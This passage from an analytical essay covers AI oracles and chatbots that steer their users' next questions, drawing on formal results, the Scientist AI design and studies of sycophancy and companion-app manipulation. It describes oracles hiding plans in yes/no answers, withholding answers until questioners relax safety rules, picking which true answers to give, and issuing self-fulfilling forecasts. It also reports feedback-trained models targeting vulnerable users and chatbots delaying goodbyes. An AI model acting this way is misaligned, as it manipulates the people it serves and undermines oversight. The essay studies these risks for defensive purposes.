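The same number appears in theoretical computer science, where an oracle is an imaginary device that answers one type of question correctly. *Hierarchical Unambiguity* notes that a fixed list of 2*ᵏ* − 1 questions can always replace *k* adaptive ones, by including every question that might come up and using only the answers that turn out to be relevant. The paper also constructs a setting in which a list one question shorter isn't enough. For problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that are easy to check, *Quantum Bounded Query Complexity* cites the classical result that *k* adaptive questions are exactly as powerful as 2*ᵏ* − 1 fixed ones. These oracles have no goals, so the results measure only how much a questioner loses by fixing the list.

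Replacing ten adaptive questions with 1,023 fixed ones would prevent the oracle's earlier answers from determining later questions, but it would also give the oracle another way to influence the ministry, by letting it send 1,023 bits instead of ten. At ten bits per word, 1,023 bits carry about as much information as 100 words of English.

A compromise is to write out the tree of possible questions in advance and vote on each one. For a consultation of ten questions, the tree would contain 1,023. The oracle's answers would still determine which questions come up, but people would have approved all of them before the consultation started. At five minutes per question, the review would take about 85 hours, which is feasible, but the tree for a consultation of thirty questions would contain more than a billion possible questions.

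When answers can be numbers, even a very long list of questions fixed in advance may not be enough. *Adaptive Query Algorithms for Relational Structures Based on Homomorphism Counts* (2025) studies questions about how many ways a given pattern fits into a network. It proves that no fixed list of such questions, whatever its length, can determine whether a network of one-way links contains a loop, but that two questions can if the second may depend on the answer to the first.

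The network is like a town with one-way streets. The questioner first asks how many junctions there are. If the answer is 50, the next question is whether there is a route 50 streets long. Such a route visits junctions 51 times, so it must visit at least one of them twice, which makes a loop. If there is no such route, there is no loop. If the questioner had to fix the length in advance, a large enough town could always have a route of that length without a loop.

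For some tasks, a fixed list of questions works as well as adaptive ones. To find one bank among 1,024, the ministry can number the banks in binary and ask for each of the ten digits of the right bank's number, and no answer affects what it needs to ask next. Adaptive questions are more useful when an answer changes what is worth knowing. If growth will fall, the ministry wants to know whether a bank is the cause, and if growth will rise, it wants to know about inflation. Three fixed questions would cover both cases, but one answer would be wasted.

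The greater drawback is that the ministry can't correct its mistakes. Suppose it asks whether any bank will fail, gets a "no", and then realises that its definition of a bank excluded the lender it was worried about. An adviser who could talk freely would clear this up in a sentence. With a fixed list, the ministry can't rephrase the question, and any later questions that relied on the same definition are wasted too. The list also goes out of date. One published in the summer of 2019 would have had no questions about Covid-19.

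Officials would therefore want to amend the list or publish another one each year. Either would make the procedure adaptive again, because the people choosing the new questions would have read the old answers. But with a new list of ten questions every year, the oracle could affect the choice only once a year instead of after every answer.

### Can a yes/no oracle spell out a plan?

A proof sketch posted on LessWrong claims that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could bring about any outcome it wanted. The oracle answers truthfully until people trust it, and by then it has worked out the best procedure for reaching its own goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of ones and zeros, which the oracle can reveal by answering "Is the first digit 1?", "Is the second digit 1?" and so on.

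Yes/no answers can carry unlimited information if the operator is patient enough to keep asking, as a commenter on aphyer's post pointed out. At ten bits per word, a 1,000-word plan would take 10,000 questions. A ministry that asked ten questions a day would need almost three years, but a program that asked one per second would finish in less than three hours. Limiting the length of each answer therefore achieves little without also limiting the number of questions.

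However, the argument works only if someone asks the oracle for the digits. Commenters on the proof sketch doubted that anyone would ask such a question even once, let alone thousands of times, and thought it would be easy to prevent. An oracle that answers questions about growth and inflation gets no chance to dictate a string. It could try to hide one in its forecasts, but a message unrelated to the facts would match the correct answers only about half the time, so the oracle would lose about half its score. Somebody would also have to notice the pattern and decode it.

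One commenter replied that a malicious questioner could ask for a harmful program and then request it digit by digit. This would be misuse by a person rather than manipulation by the oracle, because the questioner wants the program. An oracle may be unable to tell malicious questioners from honest ones, which is also a premise of the formal model of public advice in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026). A published list of questions blocks this route, because nobody would approve 10,000 questions about the digits of an unknown program.

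### Steering by declining to answer

A more realistic danger comes from giving the oracle a third option, such as "undetermined". Designers have good reason to include it, since an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" has to guess when it doesn't know. The third option raises the number of possible records for ten questions from 1,024 to 3¹⁰ = 59,049, but that increase matters less than people's tendency to drop the subject or ask about something else when they get no answer.

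Suppose the ministry asks, one at a time, whether each of 200 lines of research will succeed. The oracle can correctly predict that 40 will succeed and 160 will fail. It answers "yes" for ten of the 40, "undetermined" for the other 30, and "no" for the 160 failures, so the ministry funds the ten. Every "yes" and "no" is true, and the ten funded lines succeed as predicted. But the oracle could have chosen the ten in about 848 million ways, each leading to a different programme of research.

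Unlike the digit-by-digit plan, this doesn't require a strange question or a reader who decodes a hidden message. The ministry asks what it would ask anyway and responds sensibly to the answer. The ministry would also have trouble noticing the problem, because without funding the 30 neglected lines it wouldn't learn that they would have succeeded.

Even an oracle with no explicit third option can use silence in this way. A commenter on *How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024), a post about getting useful work from an untrustworthy oracle, observed that the oracle's choice of whether to answer conveys about one bit per question. Fischer warns that an oracle might withhold an answer until frustrated questioners relax their safety requirements.

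A scorer can set rewards so that unnecessary refusals lower an oracle's expected reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "undetermined" earns 0.8. An oracle rewarded for one question then does best to answer whenever it is more than 80% confident. If it is 95% confident and declines, it gives up 0.15 of expected reward. An oracle that also values later rewards might accept that loss. If declining leads to a next question worth 0.5 more, the oracle gains by declining once *g* exceeds 0.3. At exactly 80% confidence, answering and declining have the same expected reward, so even an oracle that values only the current question could do either.

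The operator could also hide refusals with the rule aphyer proposed for late replies, having a program substitute a random "yes" or "no" whenever the oracle declines. The oracle could then no longer mark a subject as undetermined. But the ministry wouldn't know which answers were random, and in the research example about 15 of the 30 neglected lines would be reported as failures.

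## Predictors trained to ignore the effects of their predictions

Quotas, erasures and short lists of answers all restrain an oracle that might have a reason to steer its questioner. Another approach is to build a system that only predicts, in the hope that it will have no goals and therefore no reason to influence what anyone asks next. People have argued since at least 2008 about whether such a system is possible.

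### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for tool AI in 2012 while criticising the Singularity Institute, a research group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. LessWrong's *Tool AI* credits him with the term, and *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, then shows the user that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action.

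Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument that the program has no "utility" that it tries to maximise. A driver who dislikes the suggested motorway can ask for another route, but the program calculates the first route without considering whether the driver will ask again. Karnofsky thought much more powerful systems could work the same way.

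Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness* had already argued against a similar idea, that an AI which only answers questions needs no goals. Even someone who looks at their watch and says "7:30" is pursuing a goal, though it may not feel that way to them. They wanted to answer, and they had earlier bought a watch and learned to turn their head. A superintelligent oracle has to decide what information to gather, how to reason about it and how to improve its own code. It has to make these choices by how well they lead to answers, so it needs at least the goal of answering questions. One failure Yudkowsky imagined is an extreme case of question steering, in which the universe is filled with tiny users asking tiny questions that take almost no effort to answer.

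The objection to his argument about optimisation applies here too, because a system can search for ways to reach a goal without considering ways to change its surroundings. Google Maps compares routes by travel time, not by what the driver will ask afterwards.

Karnofsky's definition has its own weakness, however, because it requires the tool to summarise its calculation in a user-friendly way. If developers reward summaries according to how readers respond, training will select words for their effect on readers, and the tool will be doing part of what an agent does.

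Yudkowsky also considered giving an oracle the goal of having no effects except through its answers. But even a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on nearby objects, and tiny disturbances can grow into large ones. If every effect carries an infinite penalty, all the oracle's options are infinitely bad, so it can't use the penalty to choose between them. This is a good objection to a goal of having no effects, but it applies much less to a system that gives its effects no weight, which later proposals try to build.

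### What training for accuracy leaves open

LessWrong distinguishes advisors, which work out what people ought to do, from predictors, which estimate what data will come next. A predictor seems further from having goals, because its developers ask only for accuracy. Abram Demski's *Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a forecasting machine, describes a problem with asking only for accuracy. Developers correct such a machine when its forecasts are wrong and leave it alone when they come true, so it gets the same approval for a forecast that came true because people acted on it as for one that reflected good judgement.

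Rubi and Johannes explain why training a predictor only on old data does not guarantee that it will ignore the effects of its forecasts, even though nobody read those forecasts at the time. Training on twenty years of bank records, for example, could produce any of three predictors. One might report its actual probability estimates, another might publish whatever forecast has the best expected score, and a third might choose forecasts that raise its total score over all the questions it will ever face. All three produce the same forecasts on the old records and start to differ only when people read the forecasts, so training for accuracy does not favor any of them.

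For example, suppose that publishing an 80% forecast of some event would make its probability 80%, and publishing a 30% forecast would make it 30%. The expected squared errors are 0.16 and 0.21. The second predictor publishes 80% because that forecast has the lower expected error. The first doesn't favor either forecast, so something else about how it works will determine which one it publishes.

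Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect the first kind. A predictor that maximises its score must estimate the same probabilities as the first kind and then do further calculations, which don't improve its score during training. This is a plausible argument about which habit is simpler to learn, but they present no experiment.

The training data also can't show whether a predictor would try to make its earlier forecasts come true, because they contain no cases in which it could. Suppose it has forecast that a bank will survive, and the ministry then asks it how to word a statement to depositors. A predictor that tries to make its forecasts come true would choose wording that makes the bank more likely to survive.

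Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-blind" if it ignores every connection between its prediction and the world it predicts. They think such an oracle would be ideal for safety but is unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to train one. A commenter asked why they didn't rely on oracles being myopic, which seemed the obvious default. One of the two authors replied that myopia probably was the default, but that nothing in training pushed towards it and nobody could test for it.

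### A forecast of a bank run

Suppose the ministry asks for the probability of a run on a bank this month and publishes the answer. If the forecast is 50% or lower, most depositors leave their money in the bank, and the chance of a run is 5%. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw it, and the chance is 95%. Forecasts of 5% and 95% are therefore both self-confirming.

When a forecast *p* comes true in this sense, its expected squared error is

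*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p*(1 − *p*)

The expected error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. The two score equally on accuracy, although one leaves the bank open and the other almost certainly destroys it. If panic were slightly more reliable, so that a forecast of 97% made failure 97% likely, the alarming forecast's expected error would fall to about 0.029 and it would score better than the calm one.

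People's own interests may not always prevent this. Rubi and Johannes suggest that self-confirming forecasts will tend to describe outcomes that look good to their readers, because people who learn that an action will end badly for them won't take it. They allow an exception when each person gains by joining in, as when investors sell because they expect a falling market. A bank run is another such case, because a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does better by withdrawing first.

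The tie also makes the oracle very sensitive to later questions. Suppose the ministry will ask the same question next month, and a bank that has suffered a run stays closed. A closed bank can't suffer another run, so the second question is easy if the bank has closed. After the calm forecast, the bank has a 95% chance of still being open, so the expected error on the second question is 0.95 × 0.0475, or about 0.045. After the alarming forecast, that chance is only 5%, and the expected error is about 0.002.

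The alarming forecast involves no immediate loss, so any positive weight *g* on later questions makes the oracle cause the run. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle that ignores later questions except to break ties, and think training is unlikely to produce one. If it did, the oracle would look perfectly myopic until a tie came up.

A closed bank is a small example of how a more predictable world makes questions easier to answer, whatever people ask. Rubi and Johannes warn that, because human life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or controlled by a hostile superintelligence.

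Even a consequence-blind predictor might reach one of the two self-confirming forecasts. An accurate model of the world includes a computer that issues forecasts, so the predictor has to work out what that computer will publish. That computer's own model contains another such computer, and so on, until the predictor reaches a self-consistent forecast. Rubi and Johannes suggest avoiding this regress by having the predictor assume that people will read the output of a much simpler forecaster. In the bank example, if the simple forecaster always gives 30%, the predictor predicts calm and publishes 5%. If it always gives 60%, the predictor predicts panic and publishes 95%. Whoever sets up the simple forecaster therefore determines whether the bank survives, perhaps without realising it.

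### The design of Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a predictor without goals is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). To reduce the risk that the system starts to act like an agent, they proposed training it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or restricting it to counterfactual questions. One intended use was to help researchers build more capable AI safely. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation LawZero and its collaborators, sets out a formal version.

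Its first stage rewrites the training data. A language model trained on raw text learns to continue what people write, including their flattery, lies and threats. Bengio and colleagues would instead turn most text into records of who said what and when. If a bank's chairman calls the bank sound, the record is that the chairman said so on that date. "The bank is sound" becomes a separate statement, and the system has to assign it a probability. Only direct measurements, proofs and computed results enter the data as facts.

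The second stage trains the Predictor, which takes a question with its context and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and all the data. A component called the Explainer can suggest intermediate statements, such as "the bank has hidden losses", and the Predictor assigns probabilities to these too. The Predictor keeps no memory of earlier questions.

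Bengio and colleagues surround the Predictor with ordinary software, called the Scaffold, that releases or withholds the Predictor's answers. One of the Scaffold's checks, the Guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the Guardrail withholds the answer.

The central requirement is "consequence-invariant" training. Developers fix the data in advance and score the Predictor only on how closely it approaches the posterior. They may not reward it, or prefer one version to another, because of what happens after people read its answers. For example, a company would break this rule if it kept whichever version brought its customers back most often. Developers can still include later events in the data for a new Predictor, as ordinary records.

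A Predictor trained this way can still forecast the effects of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues want it to, because the Guardrail depends on those forecasts. They treat publication as an intervention, so the Predictor can answer "what is the chance of a run if we publish 95%?" without anyone rewarding it for causing the run. Consequence-blindness, by contrast, would keep all knowledge of an answer's effects out of the choice of prediction.

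Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically and illustrate it with a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. The marker's chance of moving right equals the published forecast of that chance, but is never below 25% or above 75%. Any forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a perfectly accurate predictor could drive the marker to position 10 by forecasting a 75% chance of moving right whenever it was left of 10 and a 25% chance whenever it was right of 10.

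Their condition rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat mirror-image situations the same way. If its forecasts push the marker right at position 5, they must push it left equally hard at position −5. A predictor steering the marker to 10 would push it right from both positions, which the condition forbids. However, a predictor can still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and add that the protection depends on how many symmetries the situation has. Calm and panic at a bank are not obviously mirror images, so the condition might do little to stop a predictor from favouring one of them.

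### What the guarantee covers

The safety theorem concerns Predictors that training might produce by accident. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how far their answers are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss. A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the Guardrail would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than an agreed amount. The theorem states that, at any point in training,

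probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most a thousand, the probability is at most one in a million.

The proof is short, but the difficult part is showing that *R* and *C* are small. For *R*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. The Guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 moments in the dangerous direction. If it had a 1% chance of each mistake and the mistakes were independent, it would make them all with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

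A trained system's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though. A Predictor that consistently underestimated how quickly distress builds up could misjudge thousands of moments because of that one error. Bengio and colleagues accept in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

For *C*, they argue that nothing in training favours the dangerous Predictors, so training could concentrate on them only by coincidence. This is the benefit of consequence-invariance, and it is a reasonable argument against deliberate long-term steering. But they can't calculate *C* or *R* in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that *R* is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

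The theorem also leaves out some harms that matter for a public oracle. It covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, and it excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. A single published forecast can start a bank run, and the forecast of 95% is not a mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover several Predictors that influence one another. Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that the ideal posterior, used with the Guardrail, would be safe over a series of answers, because many individually acceptable answers could together have a large effect.

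The paper reports no experiment with a working system, and it lists requirements for the data-rewriting stage but gives no algorithm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Predictor as one part of a larger arrangement that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

### The Scaffold's choice between calm and panic

Bengio and colleagues deal with self-confirming forecasts outside the Predictor. The Scaffold searches for a forecast that the Predictor would still give after taking the forecast's publication into account. If it finds several, it must choose among them by explicit, human-audited rules, such as preferring the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If it finds none, it can choose the forecast that comes closest to meeting this condition.

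In the bank example, suppose the chance of a run is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, if the ministry publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 5% lowers the odds, so the Guardrail allows it. Publishing 95% raises them to 19 to 1, a 76-fold increase. If the Guardrail's limit is, say, a doubling, it withholds that forecast. The Scaffold publishes 5%, and the bank probably survives.

This works because the designers listed a bank run as a harm. If they had listed only the loss of human control over AI, the Guardrail would not flag either forecast. The Scaffold's rule is also a form of steering, since it selects an answer for its effects, but people can read the rule and argue about it, which they can't easily do with a preference inside a neural network. They would also need to check the rule for effects on later questions. A rule that favoured forecasts that lead officials to return with simple questions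 would restore the incentive to steer, even if the Predictor had no goals.

### Scoring forecasts that change the outcome

Economists and computer scientists have tried to solve the problem by changing the reward instead. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules assumes a forecast can't affect what it predicts, an assumption John McCarthy stated openly in 1956. Chan (2022) dropped this assumption in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* and showed that proper scoring rules can then reward experts for manipulating the world. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

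*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies when a reward can make an expert report a self-confirming forecast, one that matches what the expert believes after publishing it. It proves that the report with the best expected score is generally not self-confirming.

A second bank, whose depositors react less to forecasts, shows why. Suppose the chance of a run after a published forecast *p* is 0.1 + 0.5*p*. The only self-confirming forecast is 20%, and its expected squared error is 0.16. The expected squared error of any forecast is 0.1 + 0.3*p*, which is smallest, at 0.1, when *p* is 0. An oracle that minimises its expected error therefore forecasts 0%, although it believes that the chance of a run after this forecast is 10%, because misreporting its belief makes the outcome more certain.

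For questions with two possible outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found a remedy. If the forecast's influence on the outcome is bounded, designers can choose a scoring rule that brings the best report as close as they like to a self-confirming one. For instance, let *o* be 1 if there is a run and 0 if there isn't, and pay the oracle

e^(50*p*) × (1 + 50(*o* − *p*))

This is a proper scoring rule. At the second bank, the oracle now does best by forecasting 22%, which makes the chance of a run 21%. Replacing both 50s with 500 changes the best forecast to 20.2% and the chance of a run to 20.1%.

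Such a rule can reward one self-confirming forecast far more than another. At the first bank, where forecasts of 5% and 95% would both come true, the expected reward is about 12 for the calm forecast and about 4 × 10²⁰ for the alarming one. The oracle would therefore start a run there, even though the same rule makes it nearly honest at the other bank. The ministry could prevent this by asking for the probability that the bank avoids a run, which would give the calm forecast the larger reward, but it would have to know about both self-confirming forecasts in advance.

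Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that no scoring rule can provide the same assurance for questions with more than two possible outcomes. This rules out even ordinary questions, such as whether a bank will fail, merge or carry on.

They obtained better results by changing what counts as the best report. A report is "performatively stable" if it is the best one when the oracle treats the probability resulting from that report as fixed. At the second bank, 0% is not stable, because the chance of a run is then 10%, and 10% would have been a better forecast. Publishing 10% raises the chance to 15%, publishing 15% raises it to 17.5%, and the process settles at 20%. A predictor that developers repeatedly retrained on the latest outcomes might approach an accurate forecast in this way without aiming to influence those outcomes. At the first bank, the same process would reach 5% from a first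 forecast of 40%, and 95% from one of 60%.

### Setting two predictors against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), by Rubi Hudson, instead uses at least two predictors. The decision maker asks what would happen under each available action, then takes the action with the best predicted result. The predictors compete for accuracy in a zero-sum contest, so one's gain is always another's loss. Hudson proves that they then have no incentive to influence which action the decision maker takes, and that the decision maker can get honest predictions this way. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum competition makes this possible.

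Suppose a bank run is 95% likely if the ministry does nothing and 50% likely if it lends the bank money. A single oracle's expected squared error would be 0.0475 without the loan and 0.25 with it. The oracle could get the lower error by claiming that the loan would be useless. The ministry would then refuse to lend, and nobody would find out that the claim was false.

Now suppose the ministry consults two equally well-informed oracles, acts on the more hopeful forecast for each option, and rewards each oracle with the other's squared error minus its own. If the first oracle reports that a run is 99% likely even with the loan and the second reports its true estimate of 50%, the ministry lends. The first oracle's expected error is then about 0.49 and the second's is 0.25, so the false forecast lowers the first oracle's expected reward by about 0.24. A falsely hopeful forecast doesn't help an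 oracle either, because the ministry acts on it and exposes the error.

The contest also removes much of the incentive to steer later questions. If both oracles have the same information and answer honestly, each has an expected reward of exactly zero on every question. An oracle therefore gains nothing by getting an easy question about inflation instead of a hard one about a bank, or by getting ten further questions instead of none. In the original ministry example, slanting the growth forecast would still reduce the oracle's reward by 0.1 and would gain it nothing on the next question, whatever the value of *g*.

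This depends on the oracles having equally good information. An oracle with better information about banks than its rival would be likely to win on questions about banks, so it would gain by leading the ministry towards them. It also depends on who reads the forecasts. If depositors saw them, an oracle could start a run with an alarming forecast and beat a rival that had predicted calm.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment. Models trained with the zero-sum objective did not learn to influence outcomes, even when the environment rewarded them for it. In models that had already learned to influence outcomes, zero-sum training removed the behavior faster and more completely than removing the incentive did.

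## Deployed assistants and the questions people ask next

Most of the evidence so far comes from proofs, thought experiments and small simulations. Chatbots let researchers observe real people whose next question depends on the last answer. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience alone at more than 800 million people a week.

These assistants differ from an oracle in important ways. They aren't superintelligent, so even if they steer people clumsily or not at all, that gives little reassurance about a system that could predict its readers far better. Many can also take actions, so they affect the world through more than their answers. And their users can switch to a competitor, which gives the company behind each assistant a strong interest in whether people come back.

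### How ratings and return visits shape an assistant

A company usually starts with a model that predicts text, then trains it to give answers people like. In one common method, a second model, the preference model, learns to predict people's judgements, and training rewards the assistant for answers that this model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues point out that most of the underlying data record what people prefer at the time, which may not be what serves them in the long run.

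The company has reasons to look beyond a single answer, even though a reward for one answer looks myopic. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes how companion apps, which sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners, earn money from advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases. All three bring in more when people stay longer, so these companies have a financial reason to run a selection loop that keeps whichever version of a chatbot holds its users longest.

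Training on user ratings alone can also teach a model to manipulate its users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to use manipulation and deception to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

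A company might miss this in its overall ratings. If manipulation raises the share of good ratings from 50% to 90% among the vulnerable 2% of users, the share among all users rises only from 50% to 50.8%, which is easy to overlook or to mistake for a slightly better product. Training that rewards each conversation separately would still reinforce the manipulation wherever it worked. The experiment shows that this type of reward can teach a model to manipulate vulnerable users, but because its users were simulated, it can't show how often training on real users would do the same.

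### Flattery and the wish to come back

The best-studied way to earn a good rating is to agree with the user. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 language models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. For posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

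The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to the flattering version rated its answers about 9% higher and said they were 13% more likely to use it for similar questions, a difference of 0.61 points on a seven-point scale. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship.

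Participants rated the reply more highly when told that a person had written it, but flattery affected their judgement just as much when they believed a machine had written it. Knowing that an adviser is artificial therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

The 13% figure needs careful interpretation because the experiment had no neutral chatbot. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The difference may be due as much to people avoiding the disapproving chatbot as to their liking the flattering one. Cheng and colleagues reply that people often took neutral answers as approval, which is a fair reason for leaving them out but doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

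Participants also reported only an intention to return. In the three-week experiment in *LLMs as Oracles*, a chatbot that contradicted people received about as many subjective personal questions as one that affirmed them, so a stated wish to return may be a weak guide to what people later ask.

Flattery could still affect the content of later questions. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or consider their point of view. Someone who has just been told they did nothing wrong has less reason to ask how the other person might see it. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't record later questions. They did find that 75% of participants in the disapproving condition apologised or admitted fault in a letter to the other person, compared with 50% in the flattering condition.

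Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce flattery because it encourages use, and that training on user satisfaction has probably already made models more flattering. The second claim is plausible, but their experiments don't test it. The incentive to keep flattery also has limits. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after a public backlash against the model's flattery.

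### Replies that delay a goodbye

Companion apps allow a more direct test, because a user who says goodbye has signaled that they don't plan to ask anything else. De Freitas and colleagues first measured how often users do this. Across three sets of chatbot conversations, users said farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and checked them for attempts to keep the user from leaving. The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, an app that focuses on wellbeing, had none. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; the average for all six apps is about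 31%.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a scripted goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly assigned reply, and participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
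| Pleads that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Protests that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

The hint is an almost pure example of question steering, because it contained no information but in effect supplied the user's next question. In the sample of conversations that the researchers read, everyone who replied to it showed curiosity, often by asking what the one more thing was.

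The extra messages are a poor measure of what people wanted. Curiosity and anger partly explained why participants stayed, but enjoyment did not. About three quarters of the people who replied to any of the five tactics repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. A company that measures engagement by counting messages would include these replies.

In a final experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to feel manipulated and to say that they would stop using the app. Scoring replies by session length therefore favours these tactics, while scoring them by a year's subscriptions might count against them. This reverses the usual argument for myopia, since a longer horizon would discourage the behaviour, though perhaps only the obvious kind. People objected most to coercive and needy language, so a company that selected for yearly retention could still keep the hints after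 dropping the pleading.

The experiment is limited because its participants were paid to chat, had to wait for Jessie's reply, and may have felt freer to linger than people in a hurry. The audit doesn't show why the apps reply as they do. Their designers might have asked for these replies, selection for user retention might have produced them, or the models might have copied them from people, who also urge departing friends to stay.

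Observations of real users fit the same pattern but can't show what causes it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a 2026 study of heavy chatbot users, reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people who were going to talk for hours anyway may have been more likely to bring up romance.

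### Suggested follow-up questions

Some assistants suggest follow-up questions that users can select instead of typing their own. Shape of AI's design guide *follow up* gives the search assistant Perplexity as an example and recommends showing users how a suggestion relates to the previous exchange.

Suggested questions can help because people often don't know what to ask. *Enhancing Discoverability in Enterprise Conversational Systems with Proactive Question Suggestions* (2024) describes a new marketing employee who asks how some business software calculates a certain measure, gets a long, correct explanation, and still has no idea what to do with it. A good suggestion would point to the next step. In *Option to disable one-click follow-up prompts*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, a user objects that an assistant is really talking to itself when its user only clicks on its suggestions.

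The model of repeated questions shows why that complaint matters. Suppose the ministry's oracle gives an honest growth forecast, including the warning about the bank, and then suggests three questions about inflation. The scorer grades only the forecast, so the suggestions don't lower the oracle's score. If officials who would have asked about the bank choose an inflation question half the time, the oracle's expected score on the next question rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and its expected total rises from 1 + 0.5*g* to 1 + 0.75*g*. Steering is therefore worthwhile for any *g* above 0, whereas *g* had to exceed 0.2 when the oracle could steer only by slanting the forecast.

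The operator could prevent this by having the suggestions written by a separate program that isn't rewarded for the oracle's score. But if the operator then kept the suggestions people clicked most often, that selection would again favour questions that increase use, whether or not they help the ministry.

A few studies suggest that the wording at the end of an answer affects what people do next. *Suggestive answers strategy in human-chatbot interaction* (2024) tested a chatbot that ended its answers with an open suggestion, like a television cliffhanger. Its users tended to ask more questions, take longer to decide and consider more sides of the matter. These effects could well help someone making an important decision, so steering isn't always harmful.

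*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared similar conversations in which the model did or did not ask the user a curious question. Users showed more curiosity in their next message when it did, although the size of the difference varied between datasets. The comparison was not randomized, so a talkative user might have both prompted the model's question and asked more of their own.

*Enhanced Self-Learning with Epistemologically-Informed LLM Dialogue* (2026) reports comments from people who tried CausaDisco, a learning tool that proposes follow-up questions. One participant said that the more they used it, the more they wanted to keep chatting. Another was glad to learn without having to think up questions. Participants also couldn't fully work out how the tool chose its suggestions. A designer trying to steer people unnoticed would want this same combination, though the purpose here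 was to teach them.

There seems to be little research on which questions people don't ask because of an assistant's suggestions. Researchers could show some users suggestions chosen at random and others none, then compare the subjects each group asked about over the following weeks. Counting clicks would miss the ministry's problem, because the question about the bank never comes up.

The speed of an answer can affect whether another question follows. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analyses 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a site where visitors compare language models. About 23% of visitors asked a second question. Each step on a logarithmic scale of slowness lowered that share by an estimated two percentage points, with a standard error of one point. Slowness had no clear effect on whether people returned within a week, so its effect on further questions may wear off by the next visit.

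### Persuasion that fades without repetition

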